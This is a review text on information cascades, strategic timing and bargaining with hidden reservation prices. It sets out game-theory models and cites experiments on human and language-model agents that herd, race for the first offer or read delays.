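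Hashemi and colleagues gave language models the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres, and it chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each of 13 models was run in one world of 1,440 agents who could not see others' choices, and in 16 worlds of 720 agents each who saw running totals of recommendations. Eight of those 16 worlds also sorted the list by popularity (strong influence), while the other eight kept it in random order (weak influence).

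The Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∑ *p* log(*p*/*q*), measured how far the recommendations in a world differed from independent choices. Here *p* is a song's share of recommendations in that world and *q* is its share when agents chose alone. The divergence is zero if the two sets of shares are the same. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of people under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which grows quickly when a song that agents almost never chose alone becomes popular, because the models' independent choices were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's were.

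Early choices had lasting effects. The table shows how strongly a song's success correlated with its popularity when agents chose alone and with its share among the first 30 agents in the same world. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| | Independent choices, weak | First 30 agents, weak | Independent choices, strong | First 30 agents, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
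| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Copies of one model have similar preferences, so later agents might agree with the first 30 without being influenced by them. This could explain much of the high correlation for GPT-5, but not for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, even though that ranking had little to do with what the model preferred when choosing alone.

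People corrected themselves more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, downloads in the second half matched independent choices better than those in the first half. Under strong influence, the models' average change was close to zero because some worlds improved and others got worse. Hashemi and colleagues note that longer runs might still bring corrections.

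More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85. Four of the five reasoning models diverged less than every non-reasoning one. But 13 models are too few to separate the effect of capability from the effects of training or of reasoning before answering. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) claims the opposite, that cascades strengthen with scale, because large models agreed with each other over 99.9% of the time and small ones about 90%. That agreement is weak evidence of a cascade, since good models may reach the same answer on the same case separately. Hashemi and colleagues control for this with independent worlds.

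The study compares the models with people only qualitatively, because the two experiments differed in too many ways. People were given different songs than the models, chose how many to sample, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. In the weak-influence condition, people were shown a grid, while the models were given a list. Only a new experiment with people, using the same songs and tasks, could show how much of the gap is due to the models themselves.

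Songs, unlike seeds, also have no right answer. The benchmark for a song is what the same model recommends when it can't see others' choices, so moving away from it isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent deciding what to recommend might sensibly take popularity as evidence of what others enjoy. The agents also had no private evidence about a common fact, so following others couldn't cause the group to lose information it might have pooled. The experiment shows how strongly visible popularity reinforces itself in a population of models, but not how often such a population would settle on a false answer.

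### Language models with private signals

Hansen and Lee repeated Cipriani and Guarino's market with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. When the dealer knew that everyone was informed, the models' averaged decisions followed the private signal in both directions 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the version where herding could be profitable, the models' averaged decisions did so 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

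In the second version, many of these decisions were mistakes, although Hansen and Lee call them rational. Following the crowd would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did so. They avoided herding by failing to learn from others. In the example with the price at 62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 30 after an unfavourable signal, ignoring all six earlier rounds. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models herded profitably in 47% of decisions. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95, partly because chances to herd also became more common.

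How well the models used their own signals also depended on the signals' colours. The share of decisions that followed the signals was 99% when green meant good news and red meant bad, but fell to 51% when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. In 25% of decisions after the swap, the models bought on bad news or sold on good.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured how much weight nine models gave to one private signal and to the choices of one to three advisers. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule. In an investment task with signals that were 70% accurate, the models gave their own signal a weight of 0.85 and each adviser 0.71. In a legal task with signals that were 55% accurate, the weights were 0.81 and 1.55, so the models overweighted the advisers when everyone's evidence was weak. But each accuracy level was tested on a different subject, so something about legal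 cases could be the cause. Small errors in a model's reported probability also change the measured weight more when signals are weak. For example, reporting 58% where 55% is correct implies a weight of 1.6.

The prompts in that study said that each adviser, taken alone, was as accurate as a private signal, and three advisers who agreed amounted to three signals. In a cascade they would amount to fewer, because the later ones would be copying. The study therefore does not show whether a model would take into account that a long line of identical choices may rest on only two pieces of evidence.

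Instructions and presentation can greatly change how much models herd. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) found that four models herded somewhat less often than their human benchmark of 65–75%, but 90% of the time when the prompt described an investor who valued collective wisdom. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment that told a model how many others had chosen each answer. Frontier models recognised this as a classic conformity test. When they had to infer others' opinions from a discussion, the herding shrank and sometimes vanished. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

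### When someone else controls the signals

So far, the accuracy of each signal has been fixed. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a planner, such as a recommendation system, choose how accurate each agent's signal is. The planner can't falsify signals and knows no more than the public does. The agents know how accurate their signals are.

In the farmers' example, suppose the planner wants everyone to plant the new seed. If the first farmer plants it, its chance of being better rises to 70%. The planner then gives the second farmer a trial that is only 69% accurate. Even an unfavourable result leaves the probability at 51%, so the second farmer plants the new seed regardless, and a cascade starts after one trial instead of two. If the planner does this whenever opinion favours the new seed and otherwise leaves the trials at 70%, a bad new seed wins 38% of the time,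 up from 15.5%. With public belief at 84.5%, a planner who wanted farmers to choose correctly would instead offer trials at least that accurate, if it could afford them, so that farmers' choices kept revealing new evidence.

Arghal and colleagues then had language models play both the planner and a series of customers deciding whether to buy a car. The customers overreacted to signals that contradicted their beliefs and underreacted to those that confirmed them, so public opinion had to be stronger than the theory predicts to start a cascade. For most levels of public belief, the planner's choices were within 10% of the theoretical optimum. A planner that wanted customers to buy a bad car reduced their welfare by 40–50%, mainly by making their signals less accurate. It also kept spending on signals when public opinion was so unfavourable that rational customers could not have been persuaded.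 This made sense because these customers overreacted to surprising good news.

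## Choosing when to act: waiting games and races

The farmers who copied one another planted in a fixed order. If they could choose when to plant, each would have a reason to let the others go first, so nobody would plant or learn anything.

Game theorists distinguish two basic timing problems. In a *war of attrition*, moving second is better, so each agent waits for the other even though delay hurts them both. In a *preemption game*, agents move sooner than they would like for fear of coming second, because moving first is better.

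### What makes agents wait or race

Suppose two firms are fighting over a market with room for only one. Staying in costs each firm £5,000 a week, and the firm that outlasts its rival gets £100,000. Neither can plan to quit on a predictable date, because a rival who expected it would stay a little longer. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm quits at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between quitting and staying. Stańczak and Struski (2026) explain in *A Reverse War of Attrition* that the cost of waiting a little longer must balance the chance that the rival gives up in that time. Another week costs 5% of the prize, so each firm must have about a 5% chance of quitting each week. The fight then lasts ten weeks on average and costs the two firms an average of £100,000 in total, which equals the value of the prize.

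Now suppose two firms are developing the same product, which needs ten more weeks of work. The first to launch earns £50,000, minus £5,000 for each week it launches early, and the other earns £10,000. If one firm plans to launch on time, the other can earn more by launching a day earlier, which gives its rival a reason to launch even earlier. This continues back to week 2, when launching first earns £10,000, the same as launching second.

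Agents are in a race when the leader expects to gain more than the follower, and in a waiting game when the follower expects to gain more. A small change in the odds can turn one into the other. Suppose a launch costs each firm £40,000 and nobody knows whether the product will sell. If it sells, the first firm earns £100,000 in revenue, and its rival copies the product and earns £60,000 in revenue. If it doesn't sell, the first firm loses its £40,000 and the rival stays out. If the probability that it sells is *p*, the leader expects a profit of 100*p* − 40 (in thousands of pounds) and the follower expects 20*p*. At *p* = 0.8, leading is worth £40,000 and following £16,000, so the firms race. At *p* = 0.45, leading is worth £5,000 and following £9,000, so they wait. Stańczak and Struski credit Hoppe with showing in 2000 that uncertainty about a technology can turn a race into a waiting game,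 because the follower learns from the leader's experience.

Many decisions involve reasons both to wait and to act early. In a model by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, researchers want to let an idea mature but may lose the credit if a rival publishes first. Stańczak and Struski give the example of two shops holding stock they bought before the wholesale price rose. The first shop to raise its price sends customers to the other, which sells more for a while but may then run out and disappoint them. So each shop would like the other to raise its price first, but risks running out of stock if it waits.

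### Two investors who watch each other

*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models investors whose decisions don't affect each other's profits, so their only reason to wait is to learn from what others do.

In one example, two agents can each invest once, at a cost of 0.6. An investment pays 1 if business conditions are good and 0 if they are bad, and the two are equally likely. Each agent has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The discount factor is 0.9, so a profit made one period later is worth 90% as much.

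An agent with a bad signal never invests. Even if it learned that the other agent's signal was good, the two signals would cancel out, and it would be paying 0.6 for an even chance of 1. An agent with a good signal puts the chance of good conditions at 0.7, so investing at once is worth 0.1. That figure is an average over two cases:

- With probability 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²), the other agent's signal is also good. The chance of good conditions is then 84.5%, and investing is worth about 0.245.
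- With probability 0.42, the other agent's signal is bad. The chance of good conditions is then 50%, and investing loses 0.1.

An agent that could see the other's signal would invest only in the first case, and its expected payoff would be 0.58 × 0.245, or about 0.142. Having to wait a period to find out would reduce this to 0.9 × 0.142, or about 0.128, which is still more than the 0.1 from investing at once. So waiting is better if the other agent is sure to act on a good signal at once, but investing at once is better if the other agent is sure to wait, because there will be nothing to observe.

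In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent with a good signal therefore invests at once with some probability λ, chosen so that the other gains nothing by switching. A waiting agent sees an investment only if the other has a good signal and acts on it, so

0.1 = 0.9 × 0.142 × λ

which gives a λ of about 0.78.

If neither invests in the first period, each lowers its estimate of the probability that the other has a good signal from 58% to 23%, and investing would then lose 0.02 on average. Neither will learn anything more, so neither ever invests. When both have good signals, this happens about 5% of the time (0.22²), even though their pooled information clearly favours investing.

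The agents also gain nothing from being able to watch each other. Each one with a good signal expects a payoff of 0.1 whether it invests or waits, the same as if it were alone. Watching could have added 0.028, but the agents lose all of that through late and missed investments. Chamley and Gale prove that, for any number of agents, delay uses up all the gains from learning from others in the symmetric equilibrium.

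The two agents could keep some of that gain by agreeing on an order. If agent A always acts on a good signal at once and agent B always waits, A expects 0.1 and B expects 0.128. Neither wants to break the agreement, since A would learn nothing by waiting and B would lose by acting at once. A fixed order helps these two agents because one of them knows there is no point in waiting, whereas it caused trouble for the farmers because so many of them copied two trials.

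Slower reactions help too. If each period is so long that the discount factor is 0.7, waiting is worth at most 0.099, so an agent with a good signal always invests at once and two such agents never get stuck. If periods are short and the discount factor is 0.99, λ falls to 0.71 and two agents with good signals get stuck about 8% of the time. Chamley and Gale find the same pattern in general. When agents can react very quickly, the game ends almost immediately, and investment may collapse because each agent takes the others' brief hesitation as bad news.

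Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem, because once the group is large enough, the rate of investment no longer depends on its size and extra agents only add to the number waiting. In the limit, a period of very low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. If the agents are also patient, they wait until they are nearly certain, so they almost never invest in bad conditions but may fail to invest in good ones.

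### When the question is how long to wait

For Chamley and Gale's investors, the right time to invest is either now or never. *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information* (Murto and Välimäki, 2011) studies agents who will all invest eventually but don't know the best date. They see each other invest and can respond immediately.

In their worked example, the best date is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an agent's loss is the squared distance between that date and the one it chooses. An agent who believes the best date is 1 with probability *p* should invest at *p*. With a 70% accurate signal and nobody to watch, it invests at 0.3 or 0.7 and loses 0.21 on average. If a very large group pooled its signals, everyone would know the best date and lose nothing. If agents in a large group can only watch each other, they lose 0.15 on average, so watching cuts the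 average loss by less than a third.

All of that gain comes when the best date is 1. When the best date is 0, the average loss rises from 0.21 for an agent on its own to 0.30 for one in a large group. Nobody invests before 0.3, because the first to invest can rely only on its own signal. Others with the same signal wait to see whether anyone else invests. In half of these cases, almost the whole group is still waiting at 0.46. Then a few agents invest, the rest learn that everyone is late, and they invest at once.

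Murto and Välimäki attribute the delay to an asymmetry. An agent can wait if it learns that it is too early to act, but it can't go back if it learns that it is too late. So the group tends to discover its mistakes only when it has waited too long. The information eventually comes out, but too late to be useful to some agents.

### Similar decisions without herding

Such a wave looks like a cascade because everyone suddenly does the same thing, but it may be only *clustering*, which means that agents make very similar decisions. *Herding* means that their decisions are similar because some agents disregard what they know, as in a cascade.

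Gul and Lundholm (1995), in *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, show that decisions can cluster without herding when agents choose both an action and when to take it. For many ways of penalizing delay, the agent with the most extreme information moves first, so others can learn something from the fact that nobody has moved yet.

Suppose Ann and Ben each privately see a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and each must forecast the sum of the two numbers. Waiting hurts a person with a higher number more, so the person with the higher number forecasts first. Ann has 80 and Ben has 30. Ben has not forecast by the time Ann does, so she knows his number is below 80. Her best guess for it is 40, and she forecasts 120. Ben works out her number from her forecast, adds his own and forecasts 110.

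| | Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecast at once | 130 | 80 | 50 |
| Ann goes first by a fixed rule | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| They choose when to forecast | 120 | 110 | 10 |

Ben's answer depended on his own number, though an observer might think he had copied Ann because he spoke right after her and said nearly the same thing. If his number had been 10, he would have said 90. A farmer in a cascade, by contrast, would have planted the same seed whatever the trial showed.

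Like the farmers who announced probabilities, Ann and Ben avoid a cascade because they can name any number. But when investors can only invest or wait, an onlooker may not learn enough from a short pause to change their decision from yes to no.

### Who goes first

In the models so far, agents learn only from what others do. In Wagner (2018), *Who goes first?*, they also see how the first investment turns out. The paper opens with the example of Werner Forssmann, a young German doctor who in 1929 pushed a tube through a vein in his arm into his own heart. Most doctors believed this would be fatal, and someone had to try it to show that they were wrong.

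Going second is more attractive when the follower can see the outcome of the first move, because the follower then avoids the risk entirely. In Wagner's model, delay and cascades cannot occur together. If agents' signals allow a cascade, someone may invest immediately. If not, everyone waits in every equilibrium that Wagner counts as robust, and agents can roughly infer what others know from how long they wait.

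When agents are about equally well informed, they all grow more pessimistic the longer nobody invests, and too few of them ever do. The outcome can be very different when one agent knows much more than the other. A precise signal can make the well-informed agent very optimistic, and it will then wait only if the other agent is likely to invest soon. So in equilibrium, the poorly informed agent must be more likely to invest at any moment. The well-informed agent therefore takes the other's continued inaction as strong evidence that the project is bad and becomes less and less likely to invest, while the poorly informed agent learns little from the well-informed agent's inaction. Eventually the poorly informed agent invests even if the project is bad, and bears most of the loss.

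An outsider who assumed that the first mover knew the most would be wrong here, though roughly right in Gul and Lundholm's model.

### People who choose their own moment

In *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, Sgroi (2000) adapted the urn experiment to let people wait before guessing. In each game, nine people each privately drew two balls from an urn that was mostly red or mostly white, putting the first back before drawing again. They could guess the urn's colour in any of 15 one-minute periods. A right guess earned £3.50 in the first period, and the reward fell by 25p each period after that. After each period, everyone still playing saw the guesses made so far.

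Someone who sees two balls of the same colour can infer that one urn is 80% likely. Waiting a minute would cost them 20p on average and give them better information worth about 0.5p, so they should guess at once. Someone who sees one ball of each colour learns nothing about which urn is more likely. Waiting costs them 12.5p and gives them information worth 38.5p, so they should wait one period and follow the majority.

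The 54 participants made 216 decisions, 90% of them in the predicted period and nearly all the rest one period late. Some groups still settled on the wrong urn. In two further sessions, Sgroi revealed the right answer after each game. After a group herded on the wrong urn in these sessions, people's average departure from the best timing rose from 0.06 periods to about 0.4, mostly because they waited longer. Timing did not change this way after wrong herds when people didn't learn the answer. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only two sessions.

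This timing problem was fairly easy because each person had a clearly better choice, whatever their signal, and one minute was enough to reveal everything useful. Chamley and Gale's investors face a harder problem because those with good signals must be indifferent between acting and waiting.

Being able to choose when to act can also leave people better off. Brindisi and Hyndman (2011), in *The Effect of Endogenous Timing on Coordination Under Asymmetric Information*, studied pairs who wanted to coordinate their investments. An early investment reveals information and assures the other player that they won't be investing alone. Participants did significantly better when they could choose when to act than when both had to decide at the same time, mainly because they learned from early moves. Investors in Chamley and Gale's model are unaffected by whether others follow them, so they gain nothing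 from encouraging others by going first.

### How a hasty buyer starts a race among sellers

Buyers can create a preemption game by how they choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music. It searches a directory, exchanges messages with restaurants and pays for one of the orders they propose. It is instructed to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price. Each restaurant's agent knows the restaurant's menu, prices and facilities, but the customer's agent has to ask about them.

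The order of search results had little effect on the frontier models in the study, which chose each of three identical businesses about equally often. The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Every model chose the first proposal most often, between 60% and 100% of the time, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaching 100% in some conditions. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in that market.

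An agent that takes the first offer loses nothing if the later offers are no better. The selection rates therefore show that the agents stopped early, but not how much their customers lost by it. There is some indirect evidence of a loss. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers ended up worse off, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more businesses to contact received more poor offers early on and accepted them, but they did not test that explanation separately.

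The bias gives sellers a reason to pay for speed. Suppose three restaurants compete for a customer whose agent always takes the first proposal, and the order is worth £30 in profit. If all three reply equally fast, each wins a third of the time and averages £10. If they can spend money on faster replies, and each one's chance of being first equals its share of the total spending, then each spends £6.67 in equilibrium. Each still wins a third of the time but averages £3.33, and the customer gets the same meal at the same price. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) finds the same waste in a model of traders on blockchains, where spending on speed uses up most of what they gain from being first.

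The race can also make the offers worse. A restaurant that stops to ask about parking or work out a discount may find that the customer has already paid someone else, so it does better to send a rough proposal immediately.

A race like this needs a market where faster replies arrive first. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a market in which Claude models traded employees' belongings, agents took turns in random order, so replying faster gave them no advantage. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) warns that agents able to learn may discover whether a market rewards racing or delaying, and act accordingly.

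### Whether later models still take the first offer

Research from 2026 on related habits has had mixed results. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels and swapped the order of the options. Five models, all small, picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, while the more capable models chose mainly on price and quality. By contrast, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, reports a strong bias towards options listed first.

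Both studies concern the order of a list, where the model sees every option before choosing. Microsoft's frontier models had already passed that test but failed the one for accepting the first proposal that arrives. A good score on list order is therefore little evidence that newer models have stopped doing this, and whether they have is an open question.

A seller can also fix on an early offer. In a sample negotiation from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The seller's agent pursued the buyer who bid $10.50, who could have paid $25.40, and never spoke to the others, one of whom could have paid $40.11. After training on negotiations, the agent instead used its first three turns to quote each buyer the list price and see how they responded.

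### Whether language models can read a pause

Waiting reveals information only if others notice the wait and interpret it correctly. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) tested this in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* with a card game called The Mind. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order without communicating. There are no turns, so a player with a 70 waits longer than one with a 20. As in Ann and Ben's forecasts, each player can infer something about what the other holds from how much time has passed.

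The researchers paired 150 people and a range of models with computer partners that followed known rules. Some partners waited a fixed time for each unit of difference between their card and the last one played. Others treated the player's silence as evidence and played once they were 85% sure of holding the lower card. The behaviour of people and of the larger models mostly fitted the second kind of rule best. Some frontier models given the game as text did as well as people or better. Models that used the same screen as people could be as accurate but took much longer.

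People also adjusted to their partners. When the partner was adjusting its own speed too, people's error rate fell over a game from 18.8% to 12.6% with the fixed-time partner and from 14.6% to 10.7% with the one that interpreted silence. GPT-6 Astra's error rate went from 9.5% to 9.4% with the first partner and from 10.0% to 7.2% with the second. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models adapt little. The results with the second partner support this less strongly, because GPT-6 Astra started with fewer errors to remove and played only a third as many games.

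The text-based models also played at quite different moments depending on whether the prompt updated them every second or every quarter of a second, as though they were counting prompts instead of seconds. Larger models did this less. An agent that does this could misjudge a rival's hesitation because its own software checks the market more often.

Other models misread what a wait means. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats an experiment in which customers who don't know a product's quality see how long the queue is. A long queue means a longer wait, but it may also mean that better-informed customers think the product is good. The paper reports that some models treated the wait only as a drawback and others always took it as a good sign.

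Seeing others act can also make language models less patient. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the test that offers children a second marshmallow if they can resist eating the first. Agents gave in earlier when they could see what their peers were doing. The study did not randomise the peers' behaviour, so it can't establish exactly what caused the change.

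Depositors have a better reason to hurry in a bank run, because those who withdraw first get their money before the bank runs out. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated the American bank runs of March 2023 with language models as depositors. The simulated runs were partial and spread through social contacts, whereas the classic theory has two outcomes, no panic or a run by everybody. In the simulation, 40% of depositors left First Republic, which failed, while a sounder regional bank lost 6% and survived.

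In the conflict simulations of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), the models either attacked almost immediately or kept the peace. When they could communicate, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period. Even when the models knew the game would last exactly ten periods, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first. An agent planning around the deadline might have waited until near the end to attack, when the other side had little time to retaliate, but few of these models did.

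## Why bargainers hide what a deal is worth to them

Bargainers hide what a deal is worth to them mostly because of what the other side would do with the information, unlike agents in waiting games, who held back to find out what others knew.

Bargainers hide their *reservation price*, the worst price at which they would still trade. If a firm would sell a machine for as little as £60,000 and a buyer would pay up to £100,000, the £40,000 difference between their reservation prices is the *surplus*, the total gain from the deal.

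### Two sealed offers

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out how far a buyer and a seller should each exaggerate. Each writes down a price in secret. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade, and they can't try again.

Let *v* be the buyer's reservation price and *c* the seller's, in thousands of pounds. Each knows their own and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Honesty by both is not an equilibrium. If the seller always asked for exactly *c*, the buyer's best bid would be 2*v*/3, because the lower price on successful deals would more than make up for the lost ones. The seller has the opposite reason to ask for too much. In one equilibrium, they offer

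bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

To check the buyer's side, note that these asks range evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. Within that range, a bid of *b* succeeds with probability (3/2)(*b* − 1/4). When it does, the ask is on average halfway between 1/4 and *b*, which makes the average price 3*b*/4 + 1/16. The buyer's expected profit is

(3/2)(*b* − 1/4)(*v* − 3*b*/4 − 1/16)

and this is largest at *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A buyer who values the item at £600 should bid about £483, for an expected profit of £61. Bidding the full £600 would earn £46. (Buyers with values below £250 never trade in this equilibrium, so their exact bids don't matter.)

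The bid reaches the ask only when the buyer's limit, *v*, exceeds the seller's limit, *c*, by at least 1/4. If the buyer's limit is £600 and the seller's is £400, the buyer bids £483 and the seller asks £517, so they don't trade, even though a deal would have produced a surplus of £200.

To see what this costs on average, write *d* for the gap *v* − *c*. Positive gaps have density 1 − *d*, so trading whenever *v* is above *c* would create an expected gain of

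∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6

Starting the integral at 1/4 instead gives 9/64, or 84% of that. The pair miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, all of them with gains below 1/4.

The buyer and seller may also never trade. If the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, neither can gain by changing their offer alone. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes uncountably many equilibria of this game, which capture between none and 84% of the possible gains from trade. People seem to find a good equilibrium. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, they captured a large part of the gains, and their behaviour looked most like the equilibrium in which offers rise in a straight line with what the deal is worth to each side.

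### Why better rules can't rescue every deal

One might hope to do better with a different procedure, such as more rounds or a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can make the two sides trade exactly when they should, if these conditions hold:

- Each side knows its own value but not the other's, and learning the other's would not change its own. The two values are independent.
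- The ranges of possible values overlap, so a worthwhile deal may or may not exist. Every value within each range is possible.
- Taking part is voluntary, so nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by it.
- No outsider puts in money.

They also assume that both sides are risk neutral.

The proof starts with the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a trusted mediator could ask both sides for their values in confidence and then make the moves they would have made themselves. Lying to the mediator would amount to playing the strategy of someone with a different value, which can't leave the liar better off in an equilibrium. So if any procedure led to perfect trade, one in which both sides report honestly would too, and the proof only has to rule out procedures of that kind.

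A buyer could report a value slightly below their true one, pay the price meant for a buyer with that lower value, and keep the difference whenever they trade. To make honest reporting worthwhile, a buyer's expected payoff must rise with their value *v* at a rate equal to their chance of trading. In the example with values from 0 to 1, if trade happens whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, that chance is *v*. A buyer with a value of 0 must not expect a loss, so a buyer with value *v* must expect at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, a seller with value *c* must expect at least (1 − *c*)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need an average of 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6, or about £167 per negotiation if 1 stands for £1,000.

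If the two give up the small deals and trade only when the gap is at least 1/4, each side is less likely to trade and needs a smaller payoff to stay honest. The payoffs then total 9/64, exactly what trade creates. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure does better in this example, so the simple game with sealed offers is already as good as any. A broker who controlled the market and wanted to maximise profit would require a gap of at least 1/2. Trade would then create half the possible gains, and the broker would keep half of that.

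Dropping one of these conditions can make efficient trade possible. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) surveys most of the exceptions below. The one about risk comes from *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia).

| Condition dropped | How perfect trade becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Overlapping ranges | If the buyer certainly values the item more, a fixed price between the two ranges always works |
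| No outside money | An outsider pays the subsidy |
| Voluntary participation | The two sides sign up before they know their values, or somebody makes them take part |
| Independent values | If the values are correlated, each report is evidence about the other |
| Every value possible | If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 works |
| Risk neutrality | Enough risk aversion, or a large enough effect of wealth on what people will pay |

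Bargainers also have less reason to misstate values when their roles are uncertain or they face competition. If two partners each own part of a business and one will buy the other out, neither knows in advance who will be the buyer. Overstating the business's value helps a seller but hurts a buyer, so the incentives to overstate and understate partly cancel. If the partners' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the partner who values the business more can always end up owning it, as long as neither starts with more than about 79%. In a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, competition shrinks exaggeration in proportion to 1/*m* and the lost gains from trade in proportion to 1/*m*².

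The problem gets worse when one side's private information also affects what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose a car is worth *s* to its owner, who alone knows *s*, and 1.5*s* to the buyer, with *s* spread evenly from 0 to 1. Every sale would be worthwhile. But at any price *p* up to 1, only owners with *s* below *p* will sell. Their cars are worth *p*/2 to them on average and 0.75*p* to the buyer, so the buyer would lose money. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other procedure produces any trade here. For every car to sell, the buyer would have to value cars at no less than twice what their owners do.

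### Proving weakness of interest by waiting

In the game with sealed offers, there is a 7/32 probability that both sides can tell from the two offers that a worthwhile deal exists, but the rules still make them walk away. Real bargainers would reopen the talks, and if they expected to, they would make different initial offers. When they can keep talking, private information may delay a deal instead of preventing it.

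Suppose a seller has no other use for a machine and, as everyone knows, would accept any price above zero. The machine is worth either £1,000 or £400 to the buyer. If the seller knew which, they would settle halfway, at £500 or £200. A buyer who values it at £400 can't convince the seller just by saying so, because a buyer who values it at £1,000 would say the same. But suppose each day of delay reduces the deal's remaining value to both of them by 1%.

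If the buyer waits 47 days before offering £200, about 62% of the deal's value remains. A buyer who values the machine at £1,000 and does the same would get that share of an £800 gain, or £499, slightly less than the £500 from settling at once. The buyer who values it at £400 gets about £125, which is better than paying £500. The wait therefore proves that the buyer's value is the lower one, but it destroys about £150 of the £400 surplus.

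Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, introduced a model in which bargainers choose how long to wait between offers. They found equilibria with delay that does not vanish as the minimum time between offers becomes very short. In earlier models, where the time between offers was fixed, shortening that time made the delay disappear.

In their model only one side had something to hide. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, lets both sides hide their reservation prices. The paper opens with a news report from 1969 about an American and a North Korean general who sat across a table from each other for four and a half hours without a word. Cramton's bargainers also begin in silence, and each becomes more pessimistic about the surplus as time passes, since somebody with a lot to gain would have spoken. Eventually one of three things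 happens:

- If no worthwhile deal exists, one side works this out from the other's silence and leaves.
- The side with more to gain makes an offer, which reveals its reservation price, and the other accepts immediately.
- The other side has too little to gain to accept, so it waits to prove this and then makes a counter-offer, which the first side accepts.

When offers can follow each other almost instantly, the length of the second wait is simple to work out. It depends on how much the buyer has to gain from trading with this seller, relative to a buyer who would have been just willing to accept the seller's offer. If the actual buyer has half as much to gain, they must wait until half the deal's value is gone.

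In this equilibrium, every worthwhile deal happens after at most two offers, but always after a delay. When values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, sellers with reservation prices above about 0.57 prefer it to the sealed offers, because they would often have missed small deals under the sealed offers. Cramton stresses that the game has many other equilibria, so this is only one way rational people might bargain.

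Delay is convincing evidence that a bargainer has little to gain only because those with more to gain lose more by waiting. If bargaining cost every buyer the same flat fee per hour and a later deal were worth as much as an early one, waiting would cost the £1,000 buyer no more than the £400 buyer. Cramton cites a model by Perry with such fixed costs, in which bargaining ends after a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

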